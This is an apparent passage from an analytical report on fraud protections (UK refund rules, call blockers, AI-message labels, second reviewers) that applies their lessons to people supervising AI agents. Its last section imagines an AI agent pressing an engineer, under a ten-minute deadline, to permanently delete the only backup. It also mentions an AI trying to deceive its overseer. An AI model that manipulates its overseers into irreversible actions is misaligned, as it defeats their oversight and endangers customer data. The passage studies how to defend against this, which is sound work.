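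A name check takes only a moment and leaves the decision to the customer, so it barely reduces their independence. But it can't stop a customer who already expects the name on the account. A fraudster can say the money has to go to a colleague and give the account holder's name.

### Making banks refund victims

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims tricked into approving a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half. Firms can refuse customers who were not careful enough, unless vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves. The rule gives banks a reason to find and stop scams, though it doesn't directly slow any payment.

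The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which covers customers of all ages. Losses to APP scams were about 21% lower in the policies' first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group, and Frontier Economics compared firms with each other instead. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. This is consistent with the rule working best where firms had the most to lose, but firms with unusually high rates in 2023 would probably have moved closer to the average anyway. One firm reported losses about 50% below its forecast, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a control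 group would be.

The fall also leaves out scams that victims took more than six months to report. This matters most for investment scams, which by one estimate take 18 months to report on average. Losses on international transfers also rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that some criminals switched to payments the rule doesn't cover. The table shows how these uncertainties affect the balance of costs and benefits.

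| Item | Effect per year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams reported within six months | +£73 million |
| Assumed fall in scams reported later | +£18 million |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −£39 million |
| Firms' extra spending on prevention and claims | −£44 million to −£56 million |
| Net effect | −£4 million to +£8 million |

Frontier Economics thinks the true balance is probably positive, because fraud would have grown without the rule. That is plausible, but nobody can measure how much it would have grown.

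Refunds could also make people careless. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) sees no indication that people have become significantly less cautious, and firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of care. But only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the policy existed, so most people had no reason to change their behaviour.

Firms added monitoring, warnings, payment holds and specialist staff who phone customers at risk, all together, so it is hard to tell which helped. The extra steps mainly affected riskier payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges or foreign accounts, and customers who seemed vulnerable. Use of the payment system kept growing, so the extra steps don't seem to have put many people off. The evaluation doesn't estimate how many legitimate payments firms delayed.

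### Blocking calls

Some of Frontier Economics' interviewees objected that the rule puts most of the pressure on banks, although much of the fraud starts on online platforms and telephone networks. A call blocker works at that earlier point, by rejecting calls from known nuisance numbers or allowing only calls from numbers the owner has approved. It reduces a person's exposure to fraud without making them less susceptible to it.

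Call blocking should be most useful to people aged 80 and over, whose largest reported losses begin with phone calls. A strict blocker may also block calls from a hospital or from a grandchild with a new number.

The number of calls blocked is a poor measure of success, because most people would have hung up on most of those callers. A good trial would randomly assign call blockers to homes, compare how much money people lost with and without them, and count the legitimate calls that were blocked.

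### Labels on AI-written messages

A label tells people where a message came from without delaying or blocking it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested labels with 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing.

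The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 points less to 2.0 points more. It rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label, which could also be chance. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so readers had noticed the labels.

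According to the abstract, these results held regardless of age, but in the detailed results older readers responded less well to the AI label than to the human label, by an estimated 3.1 points (p = 0.044). This is weak evidence that labels would protect older people. In practice, a label would usually be added to a message with no stated author, and the researchers reported no age difference when comparing the AI label with no label.

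The word "expert" may also have made the AI label more reassuring than a plain label. The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so if the label had made the messages less persuasive, it would have made people more cautious about accurate information.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports mixed results from earlier studies of AI labels. In one, people rated arguments as less persuasive when a label named AI as the author. In another, people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from AI than from lawyers, but a label removed the AI's advantage. Labels may therefore matter more when people are choosing whose advice to follow than when they are judging a policy argument.

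The Japanese experiment with moral dilemmas showed that knowing a message comes from AI doesn't stop people from changing their minds. A label also has to stay visible, and the notice at the top of Thongbue Wongbandue's chat did not.

### Pauses, feedback and second reviewers

A warning may work better if it includes an estimate of how accurate the particular answer is. Physicians made better diagnoses when they saw such an estimate for each AI recommendation. These estimates are hard to produce for a new kind of request, and they should not come from an AI system that is trying to deceive its overseer.

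There is less evidence for an enforced pause, since Walzak measured how long people took to decide but didn't make anyone wait. The state laws don't show whether a pause alone helps, because the firm also investigates during the hold and can call a relative. An overseer who only waits for a timer to run out gets no new information.

Quick feedback has better direct support, from the experiments by Jones and colleagues with an AI that was always wrong. But feedback comes too late if the action can't be reversed. Employers could instead plant harmless test requests and tell overseers immediately which ones they should have refused. However, workplace phishing tests work in much the same way, and the largest trial of them found little benefit.

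A second reviewer needs to be good at spotting deception, and training may help. Harries, Davies and colleagues (2014), in *Educating novice practitioners to detect elder financial abuse*, randomly assigned 154 trainee health and social care workers to a lesson or a control group. The lesson explained how experts use the details of a case to identify financial abuse, and both groups judged written cases before and after. *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, a further analysis of the trial, reports that the lesson improved trainees' decisions. The researchers judged this partly by how closely the trainees' ratings matched those of the experts, who could themselves be wrong.

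Adding a reviewer doesn't help much if both reviewers rarely refuse anything. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and real users refuse about 3% of all requests. Suppose that two such reviewers check every request independently and either can refuse it:

dangerous requests stopped = 1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%

safe requests refused = 1 − (1 − 0.03)² ≈ 6%

Most of that improvement comes from extra caution, because a single reviewer who became strict enough to refuse 6% of safe requests would stop about 22% of the dangerous ones. The improvement would be smaller if both reviewers tended to make the same mistakes, or if each relied on the other to read the request properly.

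A second reviewer could help much more if they have information the first lacks, or if they haven't heard the persuasive story. Pitts, for example, had never spoken to the fake sheriff. By analogy, the second reviewer of an AI's request should look at the evidence before reading the AI's argument.

### The objection that protection becomes paternalism

Most older people can manage their own affairs, and about 95% are not defrauded in a given year. A competent 75-year-old has the same right as a 45-year-old to make a risky investment or give money to an unsuitable partner. If a bank holds her payment because of her age and calls her son, she loses time and privacy, and possibly her son's confidence in her judgement. Fear of that call might also lead her to hide a real fraud.

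This is a serious objection to the American laws, which apply specifically to older and vulnerable customers. Assessing each person's vulnerability instead is difficult, since even fairly good tests mostly flag people who won't be defrauded. British firms also vary widely in how often they identify the customer as vulnerable, from 2% of refund claims at one firm to 38% at another. In Britain the label helps customers get refunds, but the same inconsistency would be harder to defend if the label decided whose payments a bank could block.

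Delays can depend on the risk of the transaction rather than the customer's age. For example, a bank could hold any customer's large first payment to a cryptocurrency exchange for a day. The rule would still affect older people more often if they make larger payments, but it would not treat age as evidence of incompetence. It would also protect a rich 45-year-old, whom an age limit would miss.

This answers the charge of discrimination, but a bank would still hold up many legitimate payments. After the British refund rule took effect, scams took about £116 of every £1 million sent through the country's main instant payment system. If a filter caught 70% of the scam money and wrongly held 1% of the legitimate money, it would hold about £81 of scam money and £10,000 of legitimate money out of each £1 million. That is more than £120 of legitimate money for every £1 from a scam.

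Such a filter is acceptable only if each hold is short and the customer can still make the payment afterwards. Waiting a day to move savings is a small nuisance compared with losing control of an account. Customers can also choose some protection in advance by naming, while calm, a trusted contact who should hear about suspicious payments. This is easier to defend than a bank later choosing one of the customer's children, because the customer decides who is told.

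### An urgent request to an overseer

A hypothetical engineer supervises an AI agent that runs a company's servers. At 11 pm the agent asks for permission to permanently delete the only backup of a customer database. It says that intruders are about to copy the data, shows log entries to support this, and gives the engineer ten minutes to answer. The request is much like the fake sheriff's call, but it could be genuine.

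Suppose that *p* is the chance that the deletion would be a mistake, *r* is the chance that checking would reveal it, *L* is the loss from a wrong deletion and *D* is the cost of waiting when the request is genuine. Checking is worthwhile if:

*prL* > (1 − *p*)*D*

If *p* is 2%, *r* is 50% and losing the backup would cost $1 million, the engineer should check as long as waiting would cost less than about $10,000. If only one request in 1,000 were bad, the limit would be about $500. So it makes sense to delay irreversible actions but not routine ones. The calculation doesn't depend on the engineer's age or competence.

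In this case, waiting could cost far more than $10,000, because real intruders might steal the customer data. The engineer's best first step is therefore to disconnect the backup from the network, which should keep intruders out without destroying anything. Disconnecting it reduces *D* and leaves time for the other steps in the table.

| Step | Evidence | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the backup instead of deleting it | Under the state laws, firms keep a suspicious payment in escrow while they investigate | Analogy only |
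| Check for an intrusion using records the agent can't alter | Payee name checks had a modest effect on scams; physicians often gave up correct answers when an AI's citations seemed to support a wrong one | Analogy for the check; direct evidence that an AI's own citations can mislead |
| Hold the deletion until someone has checked | Exploitation fell after states allowed holds and calls to trusted contacts | Analogy only |
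| Call a colleague who hasn't read the agent's argument | Trusted contacts, and bank staff trained to ask questions | Analogy only |
| Show how often the agent's past warnings were right | Accuracy estimates helped physicians, and feedback helped students resist an AI that was always wrong | Direct, but not from people supervising AI agents |
| Label the request as AI-written | Labels made little difference to readers of policy messages, and the engineer already knows the source | Direct evidence of little effect |

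The engineer should find the colleague's number in the company directory, not in the agent's message. The company also needs to arrange in advance for a colleague to be on call, or an engineer working at 11 pm will have to decide alone.
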